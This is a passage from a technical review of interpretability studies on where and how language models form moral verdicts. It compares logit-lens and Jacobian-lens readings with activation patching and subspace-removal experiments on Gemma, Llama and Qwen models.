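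| Xu and colleagues, commonsense part | Acceptable from unacceptable acts | Last token of the question | Around layers 20 to 22 of 34 in Gemma; still improving late in Llama-3.3-70B |

The claim holds best in smaller models and for distinctions that require combining several words. This makes sense because a model needs some layers to combine the words, and its last layers have to prepare the next word. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for grammaticality also generally do best in the middle layers, so the pattern is not specific to morality.

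Linear probes can usually read a good deal of moral content by the middle layers, and they may read it as well or better later on. Moral vocabulary is readable from the first layer, and accuracy in large models doesn't reliably peak in the middle. There is little evidence about the moral verdict itself, and it comes mainly from one set of commonsense probes. Their accuracy peaked a little past the middle of a small model and kept improving in a large one, but they may have been reading the answer letter as well as the judgment.

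## Moral framing that is present before it reaches the answer

*Decoded but Unused* tests, on the same prompts, whether a model contains moral information and whether its answer depends on that information. Konrad and colleagues read the hidden states of Gemma-3-4B with a probe and with the logit lens, then changed those states to see whether the answer shifted. At layer 20 of 34, the logit lens shows almost no verdict gap, yet changing the hidden state there shifts the answer substantially.

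### One event told three ways

The prompts retell 100 events from fiction, half from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. The team wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each event, each 400 to 900 characters long. One event is the death of Hodor, a servant who holds a door shut against attackers while the people he serves escape. The sympathetic version praises his loyalty. In the condemning version, a noble family uses a man who doesn't understand what they are asking of him and leaves him to die. The abstract version names nobody.

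The model then answers Yes or No to whether the actions were justified. The verdict gap here is the Yes-minus-No score for the sympathetic version minus the same score for the condemning version. It measures how much the way an event is described changes the verdict, not the difference in verdict between an acceptable and an unacceptable act.

The versions can also differ in more than tone. The actions being judged seem to be Hodor's own in the sympathetic story but his family's in the condemning one. A reader could consistently answer Yes to the first and No to the second, so part of the gap may be a reasonable response to a different question.

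In the instruction-tuned model, the average gap was 12.18 logits, enough to multiply the odds of "Yes" against "No" by nearly 200,000. The median was 6.83, so some very large gaps raised the average. The sympathetic version got the higher score for 83 of the 100 events. In 15 of the 17 exceptions, a wrongdoer such as an executioner or a war criminal tells the sympathetic version in the first person, which apparently made the model condemn the act more.

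Two control sets test simpler explanations. The gap was still 10.78 on ten events matched for style, length and emotional vocabulary. On 40 events from *Attack on Titan*, replacing the names with labels such as "Diplomat W" reduced it from 8.96 to 6.19, so the model's knowledge of these characters may account for some of the gap, but not most of it.

### Readable in both models, expressed in one

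The base model's average gap on the same prompts was 0.04 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.16. The sympathetic version got the higher score for 51 events, about as many as expected by chance.

A linear probe could nevertheless distinguish the two framings in both models. The probe used the hidden state at the final position and was at least 85% accurate at every layer on events that were not in its training data. Accuracy peaked at 92% in the base model (layer 25) and 97% in the tuned one (layer 14). Some of this accuracy may come from differences in vocabulary, which a probe can detect from the earliest layers. In *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier version of the study with 40 dilemmas, peak accuracy was 80% after controls for writing style.

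To find out where the framing starts to point towards an answer, Konrad and colleagues used an *alignment cosine*:

ρ(ℓ) = cos(δ_frame(ℓ), δ_judge)

δ_frame(ℓ) is the average hidden state at the final position in layer ℓ for sympathetic versions minus the average for condemning ones. δ_judge is the answer direction that the logit lens reads ("Yes" minus "No"). Because each hidden state has 2,560 entries, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

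In the base model, the cosine between the framing difference and the answer direction never exceeded 0.052 in absolute value. In the tuned model, it stayed below 0.05 up to layer 22, rose to 0.31 at layer 25 and then fell. Even at the peak, only about 9% of the framing difference (in squared length) lay along the answer direction.

The logit lens shows a similar pattern in the tuned model. Its curves for the framings look the same for about 20 layers, then separate, and the gap is large at the output. This gap can be large even though the cosine has fallen, because the cosine ignores the magnitude of the framing difference. The cosine also leaves out the final normalisation, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable.

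The alignment also depends on the answer words. It peaked at 0.17 for "acceptable" against "unacceptable" and at 0.07 for "justified" against "unjustified", not far above the 0.05 for "north" against "south". Someone who read this model through "justified" and "unjustified" could miss most of the alignment measured with "Yes" and "No".

For a non-moral comparison, the team used 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of subjects such as food and weather. At layer 25, the difference between the positive and negative descriptions had a cosine of 0.02 with the Yes/No direction, and it was still near zero when the question was whether "these actions" were justified. The team concluded that the alignment at layer 25 requires moral content, but a description of a meal contains no action to justify, so this control can't separate moral judgment from judgment of conduct in general. Stories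 about rude or careless behaviour would be a better test.

### What the final position holds at layer 20

Konrad and colleagues used activation patching to measure how much the state at layer 20 matters for the tuned model's answer. For each of the 83 events whose two versions differed by at least 2 logits at the output, they copied the final position's state as it entered layer 20 from a run on one version into a run on the other.

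Copying the condemning state into the sympathetic run recovered 0.885 of the gap, and copying in the other direction recovered 0.521. Across all 100 events, the sympathetic versions scored about +0.1 on average and the condemning ones about −12.1. With those averages, recoveries of this size would lower the sympathetic score to about −10.7 and raise the condemning score to about −5.7.

Most of this information had arrived before layer 20. Copying the state after the layer instead of before it raised the recoveries only slightly, to 0.918 and 0.565. The paper reports patching only for this layer, so enough information to change the answer may have reached the final position much earlier.

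The unequal recoveries mean that the patched state and the original story interact in producing the answer. A patch changes only the final position, so later attention heads still read the original story from the earlier tokens. If the patched state and the story each added a fixed amount to the score, patching would recover the same share in both directions. In a model that approved only when both were sympathetic, for example, a condemning patch would be enough to produce condemnation, but a sympathetic patch into a condemning story would change nothing. Gemma's recoveries differ in the same direction, which Konrad and colleagues attribute to its default towards condemning.

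The 0.521 is less reliable than the 0.885. With a stricter minimum gap of 4 logits, which 65 events met, the recoveries fell to 0.234 and 0.787. If these figures are averages over events, the 18 events that dropped out must have had average recoveries of about 1.56 and 1.24, more than the whole gap. Dividing by a small gap easily produces such values, so the stricter figures are probably more reliable. By those figures, the effect is still large in one direction but fairly small in the other.

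### Removing the answer direction and the framing subspace

Patching copies the whole state, including any part that already points towards "Yes" or "No". To separate that part from the rest, the team removed selected directions from the tuned model's states and measured how much the gap shrank.

In one test, the team removed only the answer direction, δ_judge. In another, they subtracted the condemning state from the sympathetic one for each event, used principal component analysis to find the four directions along which these differences varied most, and removed those. In a third, they made these four directions orthogonal to the answer direction before removing them. As a control, they removed random four-dimensional subspaces. The table gives the share of the gap that each removal eliminated.

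| What the team removed | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer direction | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Four framing directions | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Four framing directions at right angles to the answer direction | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Random subspace (largest effect of 20) | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

At layer 20, removing the answer direction had no more effect than removing some of the random subspaces. Removing the framing directions orthogonal to it shrank the gap by 82%, from 12.18 logits to about 2.2. This second removal doesn't change the state's component along the answer direction, so apart from the effect of normalisation, the logit lens would give the same Yes/No reading at layer 20 before and after it, even though the final answer changes greatly. The logit lens therefore doesn't read much of the information at that layer that decides the answer.

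This is the same situation as in the toy model, but in a real network. By layer 28, the answer direction mattered more than the framing directions at right angles to it. Much of the conversion from moral framing to a preference between answer words therefore happens between layers 20 and 28.

Ten attention heads seem to account for a large part of the gap between framings. The team picked the heads whose outputs differed most between framings in the direction of "Yes". Nearly all the strongest were in layers 23 and 24. Replacing the ten heads' outputs at the final position with averages cut the gap from 12.18 to 5.04, a 59% reduction. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers changed the gap by only 0.23 on average. Ten other heads pushed the opposite way, and replacing their outputs raised the gap to 14.65.

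The removal test has weaknesses. It compares one answer direction with four framing directions, and the paper doesn't describe choosing the framing directions on separate events. The random subspaces are also a weak control, because a random direction usually contains little of what varies between hidden states. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how training after pretraining changes what a model does with its representations, used a stricter control, drawing its comparison directions from the same high-variance subspace. It also warns that changing a subspace can affect the output through a different pathway from the one researchers meant to test. Konrad and colleagues say they left a more thorough test of this problem for later.

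Patching, which does not depend on choosing the right directions, also showed a strong influence at layer 20, at least when the copied state was condemning. The result is therefore unlikely to be only an artifact of the removal test.

The paper used only the logit lens. A tuned lens or Jacobian lens could in principle translate the four framing directions into Yes/No scores by layer 20 and so show the gap earlier. The finding that "the first 20 layers look alike" may therefore not hold for other lenses.

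### Why the base model may be silent

Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes whether the model uses its representation of framing but does not create that representation. Similarly, *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that the moral subspace it identified can already be recovered in base models. It attributes the reshaping of this subspace to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, rather than to the later training on preferences between answers. *Represented but misread* also found changes in how models read out authorship, which it traced to early layers, and negated statements, which it traced to middle layers.

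There is less evidence about the base Gemma than about the tuned one, because the paper reports patching and removal only for the tuned model. A recovery score divides by the gap, which is almost zero in the base model. The claim that framing has no causal effect in the base model therefore rests on its answers to one kind of question.

Those answers hardly varied. Judging by the width of its interval, the base model's gaps for individual events had a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits, compared with about 14 in the tuned model. If the base model had judged the stories but ignored their framing, its answers would probably still have differed somewhat, because the two versions often contain different facts. The small spread suggests that the text barely affects its preference between "Yes" and "No". A base model may not treat the last line as a question to answer.

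Other prompts do get moral verdicts out of base models. Liga and colleagues found that all seven base models they tested favored the better act when completing a sentence. The comparison also worked when they asked a plain good-or-bad question and started the answer with "It is". Testing the framings with unfinished sentences would show whether they have no effect on the base Gemma's verdict or whether the verdict just doesn't appear in its "Yes" and "No" answers.

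*Decoded but Unused* warns that the usual way of loading Gemma-3 can silently fill the unembedding with random numbers, which makes the alignment cosine look like noise at every layer. The team used its own loader to avoid this. Anyone repeating the comparison should still check that the base model predicts ordinary text sensibly, because a broken unembedding would also produce a flat curve.

The effect in tuned models is easier to generalise because all ten instruction-tuned models in the paper, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, had a positive gap. The gaps ranged from 3.60 logits in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in Qwen-2.5-32B. Each model had a peak alignment cosine above 0.20, but the size of the cosine did not predict the size of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B's peak of 0.25 was not much below Gemma-3-4B's, but its gap was less than a third as large. The paper compares only one tuned model with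 its base model, so it is unclear how often instruction tuning makes this difference.

### Why pushing along one direction failed

*Shingeki no Features* described the framing as at right angles to the answer direction in about 65% of Gemma's layers and partly aligned with it at layer 23. But adding the average framing direction to the hidden state recovered less than 5% of the gap. The paper took this to mean that the causal mechanism is distributed rather than reducible to a single direction.

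That result is compatible with the later ones. Averaging keeps only what the sympathetic versions have in common. One story may evoke sympathy through loyalty and another through fear or coercion, and if the model stores these differently, the average loses much of the information. Patching instead copies the state from the particular event, and the removal test covers four directions instead of one. Also, a failed addition shows that a direction is not enough to produce the answer, while a successful removal shows that the answer depends on something in the removed subspace.

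A single average direction can work in other settings. Liga and colleagues took the average difference between acceptable and unacceptable versions of non-moral norms and added it three quarters of the way through the layers. This also shifted the scores of moral pairs, by 40 to 240% of the gap depending on the model. Their direction distinguished better conduct from worse, so it may have been closer to the verdict than the framing direction was.

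*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) found nearly the reverse of Gemma's pattern. It framed moral questions in terms of either a rule or consequences, and tested instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen, adding the direction that separated the two framings changed the answers more than adding random directions did, but removing it had almost no effect. Shi attributes this to the model storing the information redundantly, so that other directions can take over when one is removed. That would also explain why Konrad and colleagues needed a larger subspace to make the gap collapse.

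Shi also trained a second probe on whether an act was permissible, and the two probes' readings were nearly uncorrelated (absolute correlation below 0.04). This is weaker evidence of separate representations than it looks, because the dataset contained equal numbers of permissible and impermissible acts under each framing, so any two accurate probes would give nearly uncorrelated readings. The permissibility direction also came from the benchmark's labels, not from the unembedding, so the result doesn't show what a logit lens would read.

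### Tracing fine-tuning's influence on the Knobe effect

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced the Knobe effect in language models to layers that fine-tuning had changed. The Knobe effect is people's tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one, even if the person acting didn't care about either. The researchers had models rate intentionality from 0 to 10 in 40 scenarios with harmful side effects and 40 with helpful ones. The average ratings for the two sets differed by at most 0.51 in three base models. In their fine-tuned versions, the difference was 1.60 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 3.83 for Gemma-2-9B.

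The team then ran the base model up to a given layer and passed its hidden states through the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. At the best layer for each model, the difference fell to 0.00, 0.00 and 0.03. These are the lowest values across all layers, so some of the reduction may be due to chance. For a further check, the team chose central layers where the difference was low: layer 11 of 32 in Llama, 15 of 32 in Mistral and 19 of 42 in Gemma. If the later fine-tuned layers produce little of the effect when they start from the base model's hidden states, the effect must depend on changes that fine-tuning made in the first third to half of the network.

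This is earlier than the "mid-to-late layers" where Raimondi and colleagues locate the bias. They chose those layers because the fine-tuned model's states differ most there between harmful and helpful scenarios. But a difference can be largest well after the layers that cause it. Similarly, the framing in Gemma can influence the answer before it can be read with the logit lens.

Patching in the base model's state removes other effects of fine-tuning along with the Knobe effect. With the patch, Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.56 to 0.46, close to the base model's 0.43. The patch also swaps states between two models rather than two scenarios, so it locates changes that the Knobe effect depends on, but not the layer at which the fine-tuned model forms its judgment.

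## The same moral verdicts under two lenses

*Decoded but Unused* reads its verdicts only through the logit lens. Liga and colleagues applied both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to moral verdicts. They also estimated depth without either lens, by patching the models layer by layer. Comparing lenses was not their main purpose. They call their lens analyses exploratory and base no claim on the late dip in the verdict, the only thing they measured with both lenses.

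### Pairs, prompts and models

The unfinished sentences come from an earlier paper, Liga and Yu's *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (2025), which compared prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally" in a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper's 284 pairs are rewordings of a smaller set of contrasts. Nudging five neurons in each of two late layers (28 and 31, counting from 0 in a 32-layer model) shifted the verdict past a small threshold on every pair, and the opposite nudge reversed the shift. Late layers can therefore change the verdict, but this doesn't show that the verdict forms there, because a strong enough nudge at layer 31 would work even if the verdict had formed by layer 15.

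Liga and Yu compared moral prompts with neutral ones about matters such as the weather. A component that responds only to the moral prompts could be responding to moral content, to a request for a judgment, or simply to the word "morally". The 2026 study aimed to separate these three possibilities.

The team wrote new pairs of phrases and had five people rate 242 of them without knowing which category each pair belonged to. They kept the 227 pairs on which at least four of the five agreed with the intended classification:

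- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child
- 107 other normative pairs, which involve prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it
- 40 descriptive pairs, which judge nobody's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought

On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the other normative pairs 0.2.

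The two main prompt formats put each phrase after the same two priming sentences, but one format ends in "is morally" and the other in just "is". Only this moral cue differs, so comparing the formats shows how it affects the depth at which the verdict can be read. The 14 models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Both versions of each pair have the same number of tokens, which avoids a problem found in an older set of 73 pairs. In that set, the two versions differed in length in 26 or 27 pairs, depending on the tokenizer. The patching procedure aligned the prompts from the left, so it never patched the final position when the worse version was longer. This made the pairs appear to fall into two types with different layer profiles, but the supposed types matched the difference in length in all 665 combinations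 of model and pair.

### From the edited word to the final position

To find out where the verdict is at each depth, Liga and colleagues copied hidden states from the run on the better version into the run on the worse one, a layer at a time. They did this separately for the edited words and for the final position. The results for moral and other normative pairs can be put in order of relative depth:

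| What patching shows | Relative depth |
|---|---|
| The edited words alone still carry half of the verdict gap | Up to 0.21–0.27 |
| The contribution of attention peaks | About 0.4 |
| The final position first recovers half of the gap, without "morally" | 0.53 (0.39 to 0.63 across models) |
| The final position first recovers half of the gap, with "morally" | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.80 across models) |

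Between about 0.27 and 0.53, neither the edited words nor the final position alone can move the answer halfway. At that stage, the information is presumably spread over other tokens, such as the rest of the phrase. A separate estimate supports this. For the ten attention heads the team singled out in each model, 23 to 28% of the incoming signal arrived at the rest of the phrase and another 21 to 30% at the cue. A lens applied only to the final position would miss this stage.

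In descriptive pairs, such as a good and a bad harvest, the gap stays at the edited words for longer than in moral pairs, such as comforting and mocking. The edited words in descriptive pairs carry half of the gap until 0.41 to 0.47 of the model's depth.

Adding "morally" delays the halfway point by 0.14 of the depth, or four to five layers in a 32-layer model. The delay is nearly the same for moral and other normative pairs, whose halfway layers match or almost match in both formats. The cue raises the median gap from 0.71 to 1.00 for moral pairs but hardly changes it for other normative pairs (0.68 to 0.69), so a larger gap can't be the only cause of the delay.

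A simpler explanation is that "morally" adds a token after "is", which would otherwise be the final position. The information then has to move one token further, and some of it may first collect at "is". If so, any other adverb might cause the same delay. The team also ran prompts ending in "socially", but used them to study heads and features rather than depth. Patching those prompts layer by layer would show whether the delay depends on the meaning of "morally".

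The layer-by-layer patches also went only from the better version to the worse. In Gemma-3-4B, Konrad and colleagues recovered a very different share of the gap depending on the direction, so the halfway depths of 0.53 and 0.67 might shift if one patched the worse version into the better one.

### The verdict through the Jacobian lens

Liga and colleagues computed a Jacobian lens for the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each fit took 2 to 5.5 hours on a desktop computer, and larger models would have exceeded their computing budget. They averaged the derivatives over 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia, or 50 for the two Llama-3.2-3B models. The original work used 1,000 passages, but *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognise danger, reports that Gurnee and colleagues recommend 100.

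With this lens, the Llama and Qwen models reach half the verdict gap at a relative depth between 0.6 and 0.9. The Gemma models reach it late, and the base Gemma-2B reaches it only at the output.

Gemma-2B shows most clearly that the choice of tool affects the apparent depth. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens both match the model's own output at the last layer. A halfway point at the output therefore means that the lens showed less than half of the gap at every earlier layer. Yet patching recovered half of the gap by 0.80 of the depth in every model with the cue, and by 0.63 without it. So in Gemma-2B, the final position held enough information to move the answer halfway well before the lens showed half of the gap.

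The lens could show the verdict at a later layer than patching does because it replaces the remaining layers with an average linear effect, which may fit some prompts poorly. After a patch, those layers run as usual. The lens's scores also reflect words that may come later in the text. *Silent Alarm* warns against reading the scores as next-token predictions, while Liga and colleagues loosely describe them as what the model is about to output.

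The choice of score may add to the lag. Liga and colleagues measure the gap with S, which stays small while the answer words are improbable. Some of the rise between 0.6 and 0.9 may therefore come from the answer words becoming more probable rather than from a growing preference. The logarithmic score, which the team used for some other prompts, would help distinguish the two.

The lens results don't confirm or refute the delay caused by "morally", because the paper gives only one range of halfway depths that covers prompts both with and without the word. The depths also differ by up to 0.18 between moral, other normative and descriptive pairs, more than the 0.14 delay that patching found, and the order of the three types isn't consistent.

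### Is the moral category readable before the verdict?

The same lens can show whether a model distinguishes moral matters from those of manners or prudence. Liga and colleagues tested this using the lens's scores for words such as "morality" and "ethics" in prompts without the cue. The scores separated moral pairs from other normative pairs with an AUC above 0.75 from a starting point that varied between models, from 0.2 to 0.5 of the depth. The verdict gap reached its halfway point only at 0.6 of the depth or later.

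Because the two results use different criteria, they may not show that the models identify the kind of matter before judging it. An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a very small difference can give a high AUC if it is consistent. For example, two bell-shaped groups of scores with averages one standard deviation apart have an AUC of 0.76, even if the words in question have a probability of one in a million. The halfway criterion requires a gap that is large compared with the output.

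Whether the category or the verdict comes first is no longer clear if we go by the layer where the category is easiest to read. The category's AUC peaks at 0.95 to 0.99, and the peak falls between 0.6 and 0.9 of the model's depth. The verdict's halfway point falls in the same range in the Llama and Qwen models. A fair comparison would measure how well the lens separates better from worse versions at each layer and find the layer where that AUC passes 0.75.

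The category also becomes harder to read near the output of the Llama and Qwen models. The team compared the lens's scores for words naming each of the five standards (moral, prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic). In Llama and Qwen, the top-scoring standard matched the annotators' choice for 77 to 89% of pairs at the best layer but only 31 to 67% at the output, because the model is by then preparing an answer such as "good" or "wrong". In the two Gemma models, the best results, 47% and 75%, both came at the output.

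With "morally" in the prompt, the moral words scored higher than those for the other four standards for nearly every pair, including pairs about manners or taste. Their scores were still somewhat higher for the moral pairs (AUC 0.84 to 0.96). Anyone using the lens to detect moral content therefore needs prompts without a moral word, or at least a comparison with non-moral phrases that contain the same word.

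### Reversing the verdict inside the model

To test whether the models use the direction that the lens reads, Liga and colleagues changed the hidden states along it. Leaving out normalisation, the Jacobian lens's score for a word w at layer ℓ can be written in two ways:

W_U[w] · (Jₗhₗ) = (JₗᵀW_U[w]) · hₗ

The bracket on the right is a direction in the hidden state of layer ℓ. Moving the state along it raises the word's score through the lens. Subtracting the directions for condemning words from those for approving words gives an answer direction for each layer. If u is this direction scaled to length 1, one can reverse the state's component along it with

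h′ = h − 2(h · u)u

A component of +3 then becomes −3, and everything at right angles to u stays the same.

The team did this at the final position, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. The controls were ten directions built from random pairs of vocabulary tokens. From about three quarters of the way through, reversing the answer direction removed most or all of the gap in the four Llama models and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, and a smaller part of it in the other three models.

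The largest reported effects were in Llama-3.2-1B with the cue, where the reversal changed the gap by 112% on moral pairs, 104% on other normative pairs and 108% on descriptive ones. A change of 100% brings the gap to zero, and a change of 200% would make it equally large in the opposite direction. So the intervention left this model with a slight preference for the worse versions.

Three depths are too few to locate the change precisely, but the result is consistent with *Decoded but Unused*. In that study, the logit lens's answer direction had little causal effect at layer 20 of 34 (0.59 of the depth) and a large effect by layer 28 (0.82). In both studies, the final position holds useful information before the answer direction dominates, although the models, prompts and lenses differ.

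The ten attention heads show one way this can happen. Removing them at every position reduced the gap on moral pairs with the cue by a median of 23%, but their direct contribution to the answer words made up only 2.2% of the difference between approving and condemning logits. Most of their effect therefore depends on later components that convert their output. Across the whole model, the feed-forward blocks made about 73% of the direct contribution. A lens that reads the answer direction immediately after these heads could miss most of what they add.

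### A late swing towards condemnation

In several models, the score for the better version of a pair dips towards condemning words in the late layers, then recovers before the output. Liga and colleagues first noticed this dip with the logit lens in Llama-3.2-1B. On the older moral pairs, the dip averaged 0.43, slightly more than the model's average verdict gap of 0.39.

It would be easy to conclude that the model first approves of comforting a crying child, then condemns it, then changes its mind again. But a verdict gap compares two versions, and the dip describes only one of them. Some invented scores show the difference:

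| Relative depth | Better version | Worse version | Verdict gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.32 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | +0.30 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

The better version's score falls by 0.30 and turns negative. The worse version's score also falls, so the gap between them shrinks by only 0.08 and the better version scores higher throughout.

The real dips look much like this. With the cue, the gap dipped by at most a third as much as the better version's score did. This held for all three kinds of pair under the Jacobian lens, and for moral and other normative pairs under the logit lens. Most of the dip is therefore a temporary shift towards condemning words for both versions, which has little effect on which version scores higher.

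The two lenses agree that there is a dip but disagree about which prompts produce it:

| | Logit lens (14 models) | Jacobian lens (8 models up to 3B) |
|---|---|---|
| With "morally" | Median dip of 0.25 of the gap for moral pairs, 0.22 for other normative pairs and 0.07 for descriptive pairs | At least as large as through the logit lens, except in the Gemma models; as large for descriptive as for moral pairs |
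| Without "morally" | Nearly gone in the smallest Llama models; in several larger models, about two to four times as large for moral as for other normative pairs | Smaller than with the cue; clearly larger for moral than for other normative pairs in six of the seven models with a dip |

The base Gemma-2B shows no dip through either lens.

The two lenses differ most on descriptive pairs, such as a good or bad harvest. The Jacobian lens shows as large a dip for harvests as for moral pairs, while the logit lens shows hardly any. The logit lens results alone might suggest that the dip requires a judgment of conduct, but the Jacobian lens results suggest that, with the cue, the swing comes mostly from the sentence ending in "is morally", whatever the sentence is about.

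Llama-3.2-1B is another example. Without the cue "morally", the logit lens shows a dip of 0.00, while the Jacobian lens shows a nonzero dip. A researcher using only the logit lens would conclude that removing the cue had eliminated the dip.

Both lenses could also make the swing look later than it is, because the size of S depends on the total probability of the answer words. Suppose a model favours condemning words by a constant log-ratio of −1 through most of its layers. S is only −0.005 while the answer words have a total probability of 0.01, but it drops to −0.23 once that total rises to 0.5. If the model then favours approving words, the plot of S shows a late dip and recovery. A plot of the log-ratio would show whether the preference for condemning words begins in the late layers.

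### Do harmful words cause the dip?

Without the cue, the dip is larger for moral pairs than for other normative pairs in many models. The wording could explain this, because even the better version of a moral pair often mentions harm. For example, "Stealing medicine for a dying child" contains "stealing", and a model may react to that word before it processes the purpose.

To test this, Liga and colleagues measured how much negativity each model assigned to the individual words of each phrase. Adjusting for the most negative word removed about half of the difference in dip between moral and other normative pairs. Without the cue, they attributed the difference to the words in four models, could not decide in seven, and found that a clear moral difference remained only in Qwen2.5-7B.

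Two observations count against a purely lexical account of the dip. First, the dip reaches its lowest point at a median depth of 0.8 to 0.95, well after the edited word has affected the final position (0.4 to 0.7). Second, within each category, phrases with more negative words did not have consistently larger dips, with rank correlations mostly between −0.3 and 0.1.

The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because when the edited word arrives is little evidence of when the harmful word has its effect. In the pair about lying to save lives or to save face, for example, the edited words are "lives" and "face", while the harmful word, "lying", appears in both versions. A harmful word shared by both versions would also push both scores towards condemnation, which is the pattern the lenses show. The weak correlations are better evidence against the lexical account, although a single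 word's negativity is a crude measure of how a model reacts to a phrase.

Harmful words cannot explain the dip for harvest prompts ending in "is morally". There may be two causes, one tied to that ending and the other to what moral phrases mention, but the team leaves the question open.

### Dips in the gap itself

If the verdict really reversed, the gap would change sign. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) looked for such reversals in 17 models, using 278 pairs whose two versions differ in something like a negation or a permission. Deng measured the difference between the versions' logit scores, which cancels out any shift common to both. In many models, this difference temporarily favoured the wrong answer in the middle layers.

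Deng also copied hidden states from those layers into a neutral prompt to see which answer the model would give. The results supported the effect in some models but much less in Llama, where the dip was 0.72 through the logit lens and 0.023 in this test. If the two figures are on the same scale, the logit lens exaggerated the dip about thirtyfold.

A tuned lens trained on the task's own prompts made the dip smaller, but the dip returned with a lens trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned to remove the dip. The second lens might also have been poorly fitted to these answer words, because training on general text does little to make their ratio accurate. The transplants are therefore more convincing evidence than the results from either lens.

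Deng's statistic is also biased, because it takes the deepest excursion in the wrong direction between 25 and 90% of the depth, and even random fluctuation around zero produces some excursion. The strongest evidence that the late recovery matters comes from a test in which Deng switched off what the last 15% of layers add in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's answer changed for 11% of the negation pairs with large dips and for none of those with small dips. The same test on the pairs of Liga and colleagues would show whether the small dip in their verdict gap has any practical effect.

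### What is specifically moral

Much of what these layer curves trace is not specific to morality. Liga and colleagues expressed each attention head's effect on a pair as a share of the effects of all heads:

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| over all heads

The ten heads were chosen because they affected moral answers more than neutral ones, but on the new pairs they carried about the same share for moral judgments as for other normative judgments. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the cue (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Removing the heads hurt performance at least as much on other normative pairs as on moral ones.

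Without the cue, the heads carried the same share for pairs that don't involve anyone's conduct, such as winning or losing a raffle, where something good or bad happens to a person. The team's name for the heads, a general evaluation circuit, fits this result well.

The team also examined features from sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that Yu and colleagues used too. Features that had separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" as on moral phrases with the same ending. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to 1 to 33% of its former level. They responded about four fifths as strongly to "ethically" as to "morally", and half as strongly to "socially". When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence and the prompt ended in "is", they were barely more active than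 without any cue.

Such features can mislead a layer study because a classifier at the final position could use them to identify "moral" prompts almost perfectly, and at a very early layer, without any information about the act. The dictionaries also captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the lack of other moral features in them is weak evidence about the models.

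The models still represent some information about morality itself, beyond topic and vocabulary. The team wrote further pairs that share a scenario but differ in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In about 90% of these pairs, a classifier trained on the main pairs gave the higher moral score to the version that harms others.

This information has a small effect on the verdict. Liga and colleagues removed, reversed or swapped the Jacobian lens's direction for moral words in prompts without the cue. This lowered the moral gap by 9 to 19% in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B. In six other models, the moral gap fell by 2 to 8%, and the gap for other normative pairs fell by about half as much or not at all. With "morally" in the prompt, only one of the eight models showed an effect specific to moral pairs.

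## Does a change of lens move the verdict or only the reading?

Replacing one lens with another doesn't change the model's hidden states, remaining layers or answer, so a different formation layer reflects a change in the reading. The new reading may still be better if the new lens detects a verdict that the old one missed.

There is almost no evidence on whether changing the lens changes a moral verdict or only the reading of it. The nearest study is by Liga and colleagues, who compared the logit lens with the Jacobian lens but did not train a tuned lens. Deng trained tuned lenses on pairs of sentences that differ in something like a negation. No published study appears to train a tuned lens and use it to read whether a model finds an act acceptable. Existing lens comparisons involve arithmetic, factual recall, completing phrases and navigating mazes. They show how far a reading can move,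 but moral verdicts may behave differently.

### Shifts of several layers

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) reports that words related to a model's answer appear six layers earlier through the tuned lens than through the logit lens. Oskin built the 12-layer model from components designed to be easy to interpret. It completes the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Through the logit lens, words related to this answer appear only at layers 9 to 11 (counting from 0). Through the tuned lens, "worst" is already among the five words listed for layer 3, and "opposite" is first in the list at layer 5.

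The comparison uses one prompt and changes more than the lens. Oskin decoded what each block adds rather than the whole hidden state. The logit-lens readings all come from the final position, while the tuned-lens readings come from whichever position gave the most relevant words for each block, so the tuned lens had more chances to produce something relevant. "Worst" also drops out of the tuned-lens lists after layer 3 and returns only at layer 9, where the logit lens shows it too. Averaged over many tokens, the tuned lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36, which is better evidence that it helps in this model.

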